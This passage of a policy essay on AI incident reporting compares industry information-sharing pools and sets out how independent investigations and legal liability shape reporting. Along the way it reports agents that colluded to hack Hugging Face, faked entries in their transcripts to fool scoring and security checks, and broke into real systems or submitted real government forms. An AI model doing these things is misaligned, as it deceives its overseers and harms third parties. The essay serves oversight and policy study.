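Suppose the owner of a small website finds that an AI agent has been filling in its forms. The owner probably can't tell which model was responsible. Researchers who tried early versions of FLARE-AI on real flaws they had found complained that some questions had no "unknown" option, so Longpre and colleagues added one. The owner could now send one report to an incident database and a security agency without guessing the model. But a developer would get the report only if the owner thought to add that developer as a recipient.

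FLARE-AI delivers reports but keeps no copies. This protects the sender and avoids creating a store of unfixed weaknesses that criminals could steal. But if 40 people describe the same problem, nobody at FLARE-AI can notice. Only the recipients can, and each sees only the reports it was sent. There is also no evidence yet that the system leads people to report more, a question Longpre and colleagues leave to future research.

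### The Frontier Model Forum

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information with one another. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* describes three categories of information that they may exchange:

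- Vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and corrupted training data.
- Threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate the models, and the people behind them.
- Capabilities of concern, which could cause harm on a large scale. Examples are help with biological weapons, skill at hacking, and the ability of a model to act autonomously.

Members may use the information they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving their tests or incident response plans. This limit, along with legal arrangements to keep the exchange within antitrust law, should make it easier for a company to tell a rival about a weakness.

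The forum calls the first year's results promising. It says the exchange led to concrete improvements at member companies and helped produce practical resources on misuse, but it gives no examples and does not say how many items members shared. The companies may have good reasons for keeping the details private, but outsiders cannot tell how much members use the exchange.

The events of July 2026 suggest that members don't reliably share news of accidents under the agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic had both been members for more than a year, yet Anthropic began searching its own records only after OpenAI had told the public about the Hugging Face attack. This was partly because OpenAI had not understood its own warning signs, so it could not share them. The agreement's categories may also be partly to blame. They cover what attackers and models can do, while Anthropic's intrusions happened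 because two companies misunderstood whether a test was connected to the internet. An engineer could perhaps report that under model autonomy, but the category fits poorly, even though this may be the most useful lesson of the year.

The forum does see a place for near misses, but argues that voluntary sharing suits them better than compulsory reporting, because broad legal duties could make serious cases harder to spot and companies reluctant to volunteer early warnings. This is plausible, though it is also what one would expect companies facing those duties to argue. It would be more convincing if the forum published how many near misses its members had shared.

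Companies outside the forum get little from the exchange. xAI and the leading Chinese developers are not members, and neither are the many businesses that build on other companies' models. The forum wants to admit more developers and explore sharing with governments. For now, Microsoft, whose AI division Suleyman runs, may be telling five competitors about failures that it does not publish. Suleyman wanted lessons to reach both rivals and the wider world, so this would meet only the first part of his demand.

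### The SAFE draft

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is the only one of these projects explicitly modeled on NASA's reporting system. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software, published the SAFE draft on 4 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI's first notice about Hugging Face. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting. They belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance, which had formed a week earlier and had about 120 members.

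The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) argues that companies mostly investigate AI failures internally and keep what they learn to themselves. SAFE would collect reports in confidence, tell the affected organisations, look for safeguards that keep failing, and recommend better ones. Its reviews would cover the model and everything around it, including the tools, permissions, monitoring, suppliers and people involved. It could also publish tests and settings for other organisations to use directly. One test based on the accidents of 2026 might check whether a supposedly sealed environment can reach the internet.

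Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* sets out the events that members would have to report. An event counts if an AI system

- gets into or exploits someone else's system without authorisation,
- breaches confidential information, or
- keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that this is unauthorised.

Members would also report certain near misses. They would have to preserve the evidence, including the prompts, the agent's record of its actions, and its permissions and credentials.

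This is far more concrete than California's law. The draft also states that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable" and that believing the target was simulated does not remove the duty to report. Five days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that its models broke into real systems after being told they were in a simulation.

The Hugging Face, Medicare and Anthropic intrusions would clearly count. Claude's visa applications and the false murder tip probably would not, except perhaps as near misses, because the agents used forms open to the public.

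Cybersecurity Dive and Axios between them give the following deadlines:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Tell affected organisations | As soon as possible |
| Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data | 72 hours |
| Send SAFE a first confidential report | 4 business days |
| Publish a preliminary factual report, where security, legal and investigative limits allow | 30 days |
| Report on the repairs | 90 days |

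OpenAI had recorded the Medicare break-in by 12 August. If the reporting period had started then, SAFE would have had a report by 18 August, more than three weeks before OpenAI emailed the Australian agency. Somebody at SAFE could then have asked whether the victim knew. But the draft sets no deadline for telling a victim that is not a customer, which is the step that went wrong in Australia. A 72-hour deadline for telling everyone affected would be an easy improvement.

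The drafters seem to have misunderstood the NASA programme they cite. The Linux Foundation describes it as designed to analyse and respond to flight accidents, but NASA asks people not to send it accident reports. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, told Axios that the software around an agent is like a flight recorder, which investigators can read after an accident. The comparison is good, but flight recorders are used in accident investigations, which are separate from NASA's programme.

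Under SAFE, a company would report mainly serious events and, where it could, publish an account of each within 30 days. SAFE is closer to the FAA's disclosure programme for airlines than to NASA's system, but the FAA offers leniency in return for reports. SAFE has no formal safe harbour, as Axios points out, so a company that reports gets no protection from regulators or lawsuits.

The alliance is relying instead on security teams' habit of sharing information about threats. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been very little pushback and that people "want to share". But security teams mostly share what they know about attackers, and a company's lawyers will probably take a different view of reporting that its own agent attacked a stranger.

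The Linux Foundation promises that no single vendor or part of the industry would control SAFE's findings. Governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers". OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models caused the incidents that prompted the draft, were not members of the alliance when Cybersecurity Dive reported on it.

OpenAI and Anthropic may have reasons to stay out of SAFE. They mainly sell access to closed models, while the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* argues that open models are fundamental to secure AI. The two companies would be sending their worst failures to an organisation whose members have a commercial interest in that argument and, in some cases, sell security products. SAFE would treat open and closed models alike, but a company may want more than a promise of equal treatment before it reports its failures. The alliance's website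 still lists SAFE as a request for comments, and no adopted version is publicly known.

### Accascina's objection

Gabriel Accascina, the pilot and former United Nations official who once reported his own airspace mistake to NASA, supports the idea of SAFE. But in his CircleID article he objects that the draft has no public, non-commercial body in NASA's role.

Accascina thinks this will matter more as SAFE grows, because whoever runs it will decide what counts as an incident and what stays out of view. He compares it to the internet's system of names and addresses. A US government paper in 1998 led to private-sector management of that system by a body called ICANN, and settling the question of international legitimacy took until 2016. Accascina contributed to the 1998 paper and thinks the mistake was assuming that legitimacy would be easy to add later, not choosing private leadership.

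He also worries that only members will learn the lessons. The draft allows publication if it is safe, and he asks "safe for whom?", since a company could easily come to treat its own embarrassment as a danger to the public. He proposes that reports stay confidential and lessons become public by default. Any exception should be narrow, documented, open to review and temporary. The company could correct errors and point out real risks, but it should not have the final say on whether to publish.

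This second proposal is the better of the two. It matches what NASA does, costs little, and would help the many people who build on freely downloadable models without belonging to any alliance. To address the first problem, he would let bodies such as the OECD and the UN's International Telecommunication Union help define categories and distribute lessons, but without a veto or access to confidential reports. That might make SAFE's categories fairer, but the reports would still go to an organisation run largely by industry. A company or engineer who distrusted SAFE for that reason would be no more willing to report to it.

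Flores raised a different objection in the comments. He argued that pilots file reports because they get limited immunity for doing so, and that lawmakers were unlikely to offer the same to AI companies after a summer of escapes. He asked what SAFE could offer instead. He added that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft stray without anyone reporting it, while the public knew nothing about the AI incidents until the companies chose to disclose them. Hugging Face is an exception, since it detected and announced the attack itself, but he is right about most of the others.

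Accascina called this a very good point and replied that SAFE would at least offer "a common system of record, rather than no system at all". A common record is useful to people who want to learn from it, but that doesn't answer Flores's question of why a company would contribute. Few railroads joined NASA's near-miss programme for American railways, even though a neutral body received the reports.

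### How the pools compare

The pools differ first in who contributes and who benefits:

| Pool | Who submits | What it admits | Who can read it | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone, with editors' approval | Alleged harm and near harm | Everyone | Searchable reports grouped by incident |
| AIAAIC | Anyone | Public events that caused or could cause harm | Everyone | A searchable catalogue |
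| OECD monitor | Mainly software that collects news | Incidents and hazards | Everyone | Short summaries and trends |
| MITRE | Anyone who gives their name | Incidents in any AI system | Organisations MITRE shares with | Detailed reports for those organisations |
| FLARE-AI | Anyone, anonymously if they wish | Any flaw, hazard or incident | Recipients the sender chooses | One standard report, sent to several places |
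| Frontier Model Forum | Six companies | Vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities | The same six companies | Fixes at those companies and some guidance |
| SAFE (draft) | Members | Listed agent incidents and certain near misses | SAFE and, in part, affected organisations and the public | Recommended safeguards, tests and settings |

Four of aviation's seven tests apply directly to a pool of reports. The other three concern punishment, investigation and repairs.

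| Pool | Neutral recipient | Near misses | De-identification | Lessons for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Yes | In principle, but few become known | No, entries usually name the company | Partly, open to all but thin on causes |
| AIAAIC | Yes | Only if they become public | No | Partly, for the same reason |
| OECD monitor | Yes | Only if the press covers them | No | Partly, for the same reason |
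| MITRE | Yes | Partly, since a breach of policy can count without harm | Unclear | No |
| FLARE-AI | Depends on whom the sender chooses | Yes | Partly, the sender can stay anonymous but the report may name the developer | Depends on the recipients |
| Frontier Model Forum | No, the members are competitors | Partly | Unclear | No |
| SAFE (draft) | Promised, but industry would largely run it | Partly | Partly, reports are confidential but members may also publish accounts | Partly, if SAFE publishes its guidance |

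No pool passes all four. The public catalogues are neutral and open, but they list a failure only after somebody else has made it public. The Frontier Model Forum's members know about failures that aren't public, but they keep the lessons among themselves. NASA avoids this trade-off by removing names from reports, but it is harder to hide the source when only a handful of companies could have sent the report. SAFE might hide sources better than the forum could, because many of its reports would come from the much larger number of companies that use AI agents.

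### From reports to lessons

Even a full database would improve safety only if people learned from its reports. Sidhu and colleagues describe several obstacles to this, starting with how to count incidents. For example, Claude submitted 20 visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. A database could defensibly record this as one incident, two or 20. Until databases agree on a rule, a rise in the number of incidents may reflect only a change in counting method.

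Classification causes more trouble. Some schemes sort incidents by harm and others by cause. Anthropic's false murder tip belongs with other trivial nuisances when sorted by harm, but another developer would want to find it by cause, among cases in which a developer gave an agent an open-ended task on real websites. A database can use both kinds of scheme, and the AI Incident Database hosts several. But according to Sidhu and colleagues, its editors have not applied any of them to the whole collection, so nobody can reliably search all of it by cause. Categories also go out of date quickly. A scheme based on the AI methods of ten years ago would now put most incidents under "other".

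A report that only has to alert an investigator can be a few lines long, but one that others are meant to learn from has to explain the cause. The European Commission's form for serious incidents initially requires only what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the full explanation to a later report. The OECD asks for much more from the start. The Commission's approach is more realistic, since OpenAI needed more than a month to explain the Hugging Face attack, but it depends on somebody following up.

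Sidhu and colleagues describe a method for tracing an agent's failure to how its developer built it, to circumstances such as the tools it could use, and to mistakes such as misreading an instruction. An investigator needs the agent's logs to apply this method, but the public catalogues contain mostly news stories. Another researcher has used language models to infer likely causes from incident reports. This may suggest where to look, but a model can't recover details that the journalist never learned.

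Patterns across many incidents are also hard to establish. Aviation and shipping use past events to forecast future ones, and Sidhu and colleagues hope that AI can borrow their methods. But forecasting how often something will happen requires knowing its past frequency, and Atherton warns that clusters in the AI Incident Database don't show this. The catalogues also lack a figure like aviation's count of flights to compare their totals with. No widely used system collects near misses, which are the most plentiful source of early warnings in other industries.

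Software can do some of the clerical work. Russo and colleagues trained models to compare a new report with the incidents already on file and list the most likely matches, so editors don't have to search for them. The models did better when given the full description as well as the title. This should help a small team of editors keep up with the growing number of reports, though it only shows which reports belong together, not why the failure happened.

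Sidhu and colleagues propose common rules for monitoring and a standard reporting template. These would make incidents easier to compare, and they are a worthwhile first step while the databases are still fairly young. But hospitals had too few investigators, even with plenty of forms. The AI databases are in a similar position, and their editors also have no right to see a developer's logs or question its engineers.

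## Investigating independently and checking the fix

An outside investigator with access to a developer's logs and engineers can add to a report by working out the causes of the failure and checking that the remedy works. OpenAI's first repair in July 2026 shows why the check matters. Agents were back on the internet within a day of the tests restarting, and no outsider was in a position to ask whether the repair had dealt with the cause.

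### Six days at OpenAI

The closest AI has come to an accident investigation was after the Hugging Face break-in. On 28 July METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed that companies log cases of agents defying their developers' intentions and open the most serious to deeper investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that METR reached an agreement the next day with OpenAI, which had asked for the analysis.

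Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The agreement listed seven questions, the last at OpenAI's request: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed.

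All seven questions are about the agents, not OpenAI's staff. The agreed period, 26 June to 13 July, includes the day on-call staff let a test continue after an alarm, but the investigators had no mandate to ask why. The agreement also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs.

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could request data and they spoke to nine researchers. They started with about 80 transcripts, which are records of an agent's actions and reasoning, and soon received 200 more. To test how complete this set was, they searched it for the agents that had written 15 messages about the attack, and found only three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the set held roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. It invited the investigators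 back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. The final set covered a bit over 90 per cent of the relevant activity.

They learned only on this last visit that agents had succeeded in faking entries in their own transcripts. The discovery came from asking how much was missing, a question that a company summarising its own data might never have had to answer.

### What the investigators found

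About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs are impossible to break into by the permitted route. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, found one another and began to cooperate. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some settings, which might explain why they did so here, but the investigators could not pursue this explanation.

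At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained faked entries. These entries all appear to have been small trials. The agents' reasoning suggests that they were trying to fool the automatic scoring. It rarely mentioned hiding from people but often mentioned getting past automated security checks, including OpenAI's. This evidence is relevant to the open question of whether California's law covered the attack.

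Wijk and colleagues also searched for agents that had thought of warning a human. They found between three and six, none of which had done it. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, or that they had no obvious way to report. A developer could quickly test a remedy by giving its agents a reporting channel and telling them to use it.

OpenAI's own report, published the same day, covers a longer period, beginning in May, and more of the company, including the missed warnings. Its summary of the break-in emphasizes the agents' search for material that would help with the tasks, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main aim was to learn how the scoring worked. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's report included none of its employees' reasoning. The outside investigators could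 not supply it, so the public has only OpenAI's account of how its staff handled the warnings.

OpenAI drew on the outside team's work, but the team did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims, so the two reports do not confirm each other.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. These AI readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5 per cent of the agents under investigation. The readers made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they read about. In one case, a reader failed to make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as routine diagnostics. Wijk and colleagues say they cannot rule out that the reader lied to them.

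### Compared with an air accident investigation

The NTSB works on very different terms:

| | NTSB | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Can subpoena records and witnesses | None; OpenAI chose what to provide |
| Funding | Congress | METR's own funds, plus free use of OpenAI's models |
| The company's part | Helps establish the facts, but not the NTSB's conclusions | Set the dates, added a question, supplied the data and commented on drafts |
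| Control of publication | The NTSB | OpenAI could redact anything not already public |
| Recommendations | Public, and addressed to whoever can act | Repairs were out of scope |
| Follow-up | The NTSB tracks and grades the responses | None |

OpenAI cooperated well, so a subpoena might have added little on the seven agreed questions, but it would have mattered more for the questions OpenAI left out. An NTSB investigator would expect to interview the on-call staff.

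An airline or manufacturer that takes part in an NTSB investigation needs the agency's consent to release information from it, whereas at OpenAI, the company decided what the investigators could release. It limited them to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in their private report, and withheld some details of how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators could say where they had left something out, and they report no unexplained redaction that was important to their conclusions.

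*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* was at least partly independent of OpenAI, since the investigators showed the company that its data was incomplete and published findings that embarrassed it. A commenter on the forum version went too far in arguing that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", but was right that OpenAI could refuse future access if it disliked the result. Wijk and colleagues admit that a similar pressure influenced judgement calls in drafting and redaction, because they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, though they stand by their conclusions.

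The NTSB cannot force anyone to adopt its recommendations. But the transport secretary must respond within 90 days to those addressed to the department, and the public can see which ones remain open. OpenAI published a plan covering security, monitoring, alignment and incident response, but no outside body has a comparable duty to track it.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

On 18 September GovAI, a research group that studies AI policy, published *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief by Zaheed Kara on what the law should require. Kara writes that the voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons but that their narrow scope left important questions open. Three of the seven recommendations would bring in more reports by making near misses reportable, including failures during training, testing and internal use, and trying out safe harbours for companies that report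 early and candidly. The other four deal with what happens once a failure is known.

Kara would require an independent investigation of any sufficiently serious incident or near miss. The EU requires developers to report serious incidents but not to let an outsider investigate them. Including near misses is the boldest part of the proposal and probably the most useful. If an investigator had been called in when OpenAI's internal system crashed in early July, before the Hugging Face attack, they might have learned about the message board from the team that had noticed it in May. OpenAI's response to the June alarm suggests that developers should not decide alone which near misses are serious enough to investigate.

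Kara also wants more reliable ways to tell which agent did something and whose agent it was. Hugging Face had to announce its break-in without knowing which company's models were responsible. Agents could carry an identifier that websites can read, which would help the owner of a small site trace a strange form submission. It would help less when an agent uses stolen credentials, as OpenAI's did. In those cases, investigators have to match the victim's logs with the developer's, which works only if the developer has kept good logs.

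### The records an investigator needs

The brief therefore also asks lawmakers to specify which data developers must preserve. An earlier paper, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), sorts the causes of incidents into three groups: how the developer built and trained the agent, the circumstances the agent was working in, and the agent's errors in understanding the situation or deciding what to do. According to the paper, an investigator needs activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools to tell these causes apart.

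Claude's visa applications show what each record would contribute. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic had meant Claude to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The practice copy failed to load, so Claude found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it.

- The activity log, including the model's reasoning, would show whether it realised that the second form was real.
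- Information about its tools would show why the practice page failed and why the browser could reach the live site.
- The system documentation would show what the instructions said about staying on the practice copy, and whether training had rewarded the model for finishing blocked tasks by other means.

An investigator with access to the model could also break the practice page again in a sealed environment and see what happens. Wijk and colleagues could not do this with the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and closed it to research. That was a reasonable precaution, but a preservation rule would need to let investigators run such a model under controlled conditions.

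OpenAI's records had other gaps. The transcripts did not give the time of each action, so the investigators estimated it from moments when an agent checked the clock. Their estimates were usually accurate to within seconds, but one was off by about nine hours. Technical resets had erased some of the record, and agents had falsified a little more of it. A useful rule would require developers to record the time of every action and store the record where the agent cannot alter it. It would also have to protect any private information about users in the logs.

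Ezell and colleagues borrow from a scheme that aviation uses to classify human error at four levels: the unsafe act, the conditions that led to it, poor supervision, and the influence of the organisation. Their list of causes mostly concerns the agent and its surroundings. To examine supervision and the organisation, an investigator would need further records, such as alarm histories, staff messages and the minutes of decisions to restart a test. METR and Redwood's agreement left out these two levels almost entirely.

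### Checking the repair

Kara's last recommendation is that developers must plan how to fix a failure, someone must check that they have done it, and the lessons must reach the whole industry. A written plan would be easy to produce and would be little proof that the failure had been fixed. After the July repair and before OpenAI restarted the full tests, a checker could have run test agents in the rebuilt environment to see whether any reached the internet. The checker could also have set off an alarm to see whether it reached someone with the authority to stop a run.

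Such checks would have to continue because developers replace models and test environments quickly, and a barrier that holds against one model may fail against the next.

### Who should investigate

Contracted evaluators such as METR can start fastest. METR and Redwood began work eight days after OpenAI's public notice and published four weeks later. Such evaluators already have staff who understand the models, and companies may speak more freely to evaluators they invited than to officials. Evaluators also need not depend on the developer for funding. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, partly to investigate incidents.

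Their weakness is that the company sets the terms, which can change from one job to the next. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's account of its own risks for METR. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October the company agreed to give METR's researchers the same kind of access to its systems as employees have. But better access also gave METR more evidence that it could not publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI is speeding up the company's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

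A regulator can demand evidence from an unwilling company. The EU's AI Office is already investigating OpenAI, so this option needs no new institution. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) goes further and would have governments treat advanced AI like nuclear power and aviation, with a compulsory system for incidents that threaten national security. However, it covers only deployed systems, and many of the failures of 2026 happened in testing or internal use.

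The drawback is that a regulator can also punish, so staff will answer its questions with a lawyer beside them. A regulator may even have to judge its own conduct. California's emergency office, for example, would be badly placed to investigate whether it was right to say that the Hugging Face attack was not reportable.

In 2024, Dixon and Frase proposed a dedicated board as part of their hybrid system. The board would have the power to obtain evidence but not to fine anyone, and it could criticise both developers and regulators. This is the best arrangement for the most serious cases, but it would take the longest to set up because it needs a law, a budget and staff.

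Cost is the weakest objection to independent investigation. The computing for METR and Redwood's investigation would have cost about $400,000, which is small compared with the cost of training a leading model. A board could also investigate only a few escapes each year, choosing those that seem likely to teach something new.

A government board would have more trouble finding experts than money. Three people investigated the most serious AI accident of the summer, and the board would have to recruit from the same small group as the developers, who can pay far more. The NTSB eases a similar shortage by having the manufacturer's engineers help under its direction. An AI board could use the developer's engineers in the same way, and could also hire METR or its competitors. Those outside investigators would bring the same skills but answer to the board, and the company under investigation would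 no longer control what they publish.

Secrecy is harder to resolve, because a full account may reveal how to repeat an attack or how a company trains its models. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a forum post, suggests telling evaluators and officials much more than the public, and sharing the details of an attack only with those who need them to fix it. Any secrecy should be justified by a specific risk and open to later review. Under that rule, a board could see everything and publish less, but it would still face difficult cases. For example, Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Such redactions protect its business, but they may also protect the public if faster AI development is itself dangerous. A board would at least have no commercial stake in deciding whether to allow them.

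## Protecting those who report from legal consequences

An investigation into why an AI agent broke into a stranger's computer also produces much of the evidence against the company that ran the agent. Hoefer points out that a candid report may state what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew at the time. Other developers need these details to avoid the same failure, but a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor could also use them against the company. Its lawyers may therefore advise it to write down as little as possible, even if its engineers would like to share the lesson.

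### Evidence of what the company knew

Suppose a developer is testing an AI agent, and the agent wipes a small firm's customer database. To win a negligence claim in an American court, the firm generally has to prove that the developer owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused the loss by that failure. The failure is hard for the firm to prove, because most of the evidence is in the developer's logs. A published report can supply that evidence, and the developer can't have the report excluded as hearsay, because a company's own statements are admissible against it.

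A claimant's lawyer could, for example, use OpenAI's August report against the company. The lawyer could cite the missed warnings of May and June to argue that the danger was foreseeable, and the unused monitoring to argue that OpenAI had a precaution available.

A near miss harms nobody, so usually nobody can sue over it, but a report of one can create legal risk later. If a company files 40 near-miss reports and fixes 35 of the faults, it has documented five hazards that it knew about and left in place. If one of those hazards then hurts someone, the report becomes evidence that the company had been warned.

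American law already tries to keep fear of liability from discouraging repairs. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant can't use a repair made after an injury to prove negligence or a defect. Without the rule, a company might leave a hazard alone for fear that fixing it would be taken as an admission of fault.

The rule has several gaps. A claimant may still bring up the repair for other reasons, such as contradicting a witness or showing that a precaution was feasible if the company denies it. The rule also covers only measures taken after the injury. OpenAI blocked the known weaknesses in its internal system on 5 July, six days before its agents began entering Hugging Face's systems, so anyone suing over that break-in could probably cite the earlier repair. Many federal courts apply the rule to the repair itself but not to the investigation behind it. A company can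 therefore add a network filter fairly safely, but a jury may see its explanation of why the old filter failed.

State rules differ. California, where several of the largest developers are based, has a similar rule for negligence claims, but its supreme court decided in 1974 that the rule doesn't apply to claims over defective products that don't require proof of negligence.

### Losing privilege by sharing

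Companies often have their lawyers direct an investigation, hoping to keep the findings out of court. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, and a related doctrine protects documents prepared because of expected litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts, so an engineer who saw an alarm may have to testify about it even if the lawyers' report on it is protected.

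A company that shows a privileged analysis to an outside evaluator, a rival or a regulator usually loses the privilege for what it has shared. Most federal appeals courts that have considered the question have refused to let a company give a privileged document to the government and then withhold it from private claimants. A report is useful to the industry only if it leaves the company, so reporting conflicts with ordinary legal caution.

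These protections can fail, as they did for Capital One after its 2019 data breach. The bank's lawyers had directed a security firm's investigation, but in 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to give the firm's report to customers who were suing. The court thought the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway, and noted that about 50 employees and four regulators had received copies.

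Lawyers have responded by discouraging people from writing such reports. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed people who work on data breaches and found that lawyers often restrict who sees the findings and may tell investigators not to put recommendations in writing. An AI developer that followed the same advice would have trouble teaching even its own engineers what went wrong. Hoefer notes that the federal guidance on control incidents instead recommends root-cause analyses, after-action reports and tamper-proof logs. A company that follows this guidance creates records it may later have to hand over.

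### Regulators and prosecutors

Regulators in California and the EU may act on what a company reports to them, and a break-in by an AI agent could also lead to criminal liability.

The main American computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Victims can also sue under the act, typically if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year. The word "intentionally" gives developers a strong defence when the access resulted from a mistake. If an engineer misconfigured a network filter and an AI agent got into someone else's computer as a result, a prosecutor would have trouble persuading a court that the engineer intended it.

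The defence gets weaker if staff learned that agents were breaking out and let them carry on. A thorough report has to cover whether they did, since other developers need to know whether the alarms failed or people ignored them. That information may expose individuals as well as the company to legal action. An agent can also break into computers in several countries, as the Medicare case showed, and an assurance from American prosecutors would not bind Australian ones.

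Concealing a failure also carries legal risk. In 2022 a jury convicted Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and concealing a crime, after he hid a 2016 data breach from the agency. Sullivan had arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant for people who find security flaws. Shareholders may also sue a listed company that publishes a reassuring account of a failure and leaves out problems it knows about.

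These risks are smaller for a developer that has just found a previously unnoticed intrusion in its own logs. When Uber was breached, the FTC was already investigating the company's security, and Sullivan was helping Uber respond to that investigation. A developer with no open investigation and no legal duty to report has much less reason to fear a similar prosecution.

### Contracts, trade secrets and insurance

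A failure often involves someone else's confidential information. Anthropic's intrusions, for example, resulted partly from a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied its test environment. Contracts between developers and suppliers commonly forbid them from disclosing each other's technical details, so a developer may need the supplier's consent to explain what went wrong. If the supplier refuses, the developer can still warn people to check that their tests are actually sealed, but it may have to leave out how the mistake arose.

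The law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a company that publishes how it trained a misbehaving model permanently loses protection for the methods it reveals. It can mostly avoid this by sharing the information in confidence, under an agreement that limits what recipients may do with it.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives engineers some protection of their own. Individuals are not liable under the Act for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. But most near misses violate no law, and an industry exchange such as SAFE is not part of the government, so the Act would do little to protect engineers who share the most ordinary and useful lessons.

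Liability insurance can also discourage candour. Many policies forbid the policyholder to admit liability without the insurer's consent. A developer that admitted fault in an apology to a victim before getting that consent could put its cover at risk.

### The subscribers' antitrust suit

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Telling a rival to check its network filter does not restrain trade, but discussing a dangerous capability is riskier. If one company mentions that it is delaying a model it cannot yet control, and the other then delays its own, someone could argue that the two agreed to hold back their products.

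Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini made a broader version of this argument on 18 September 2026, when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They claim that the companies agreed to slow the development of AI, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). The subscribers want an injunction and triple damages, and hope to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

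The suit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, relies almost entirely on what the companies' leaders said in public. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for industry-wide coordination to slow AI progress. Elon Musk endorsed it within about an hour, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed the same day. The complaint treats the essay as an offer and the replies as acceptances.

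Amodei had written that the government would need to grant a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the plaintiffs use this request as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating. Altman replied that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption, which the plaintiffs cite as proof of intent. According to Huamani, they also say they do not object to companies asking for an exemption. That is hard to reconcile with using Amodei's request against him. A company's lawyer may well conclude that it is safer not to ask in public whether safety talks are legal.

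The case has obvious difficulties. Four executives can praise the same idea without having made an agreement. According to Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, the plaintiffs also concede that the alleged slowdown has not yet affected any product, but they argue that the companies have already changed their incentives to invest and release models.

The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. They don't challenge the exchange of incident reports, and a court could rule for them without making such an exchange illegal. But triple damages for a nationwide class of subscribers would be a very large sum, and a cautious company might avoid conversations that are probably lawful rather than take even a small risk of paying it.

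As of 3 October, none of the four companies had answered the complaint, and the court had not certified a class. The companies' answers were due in mid-October. The court has scheduled the first case conference for 23 December.

### The nonprofits' suit

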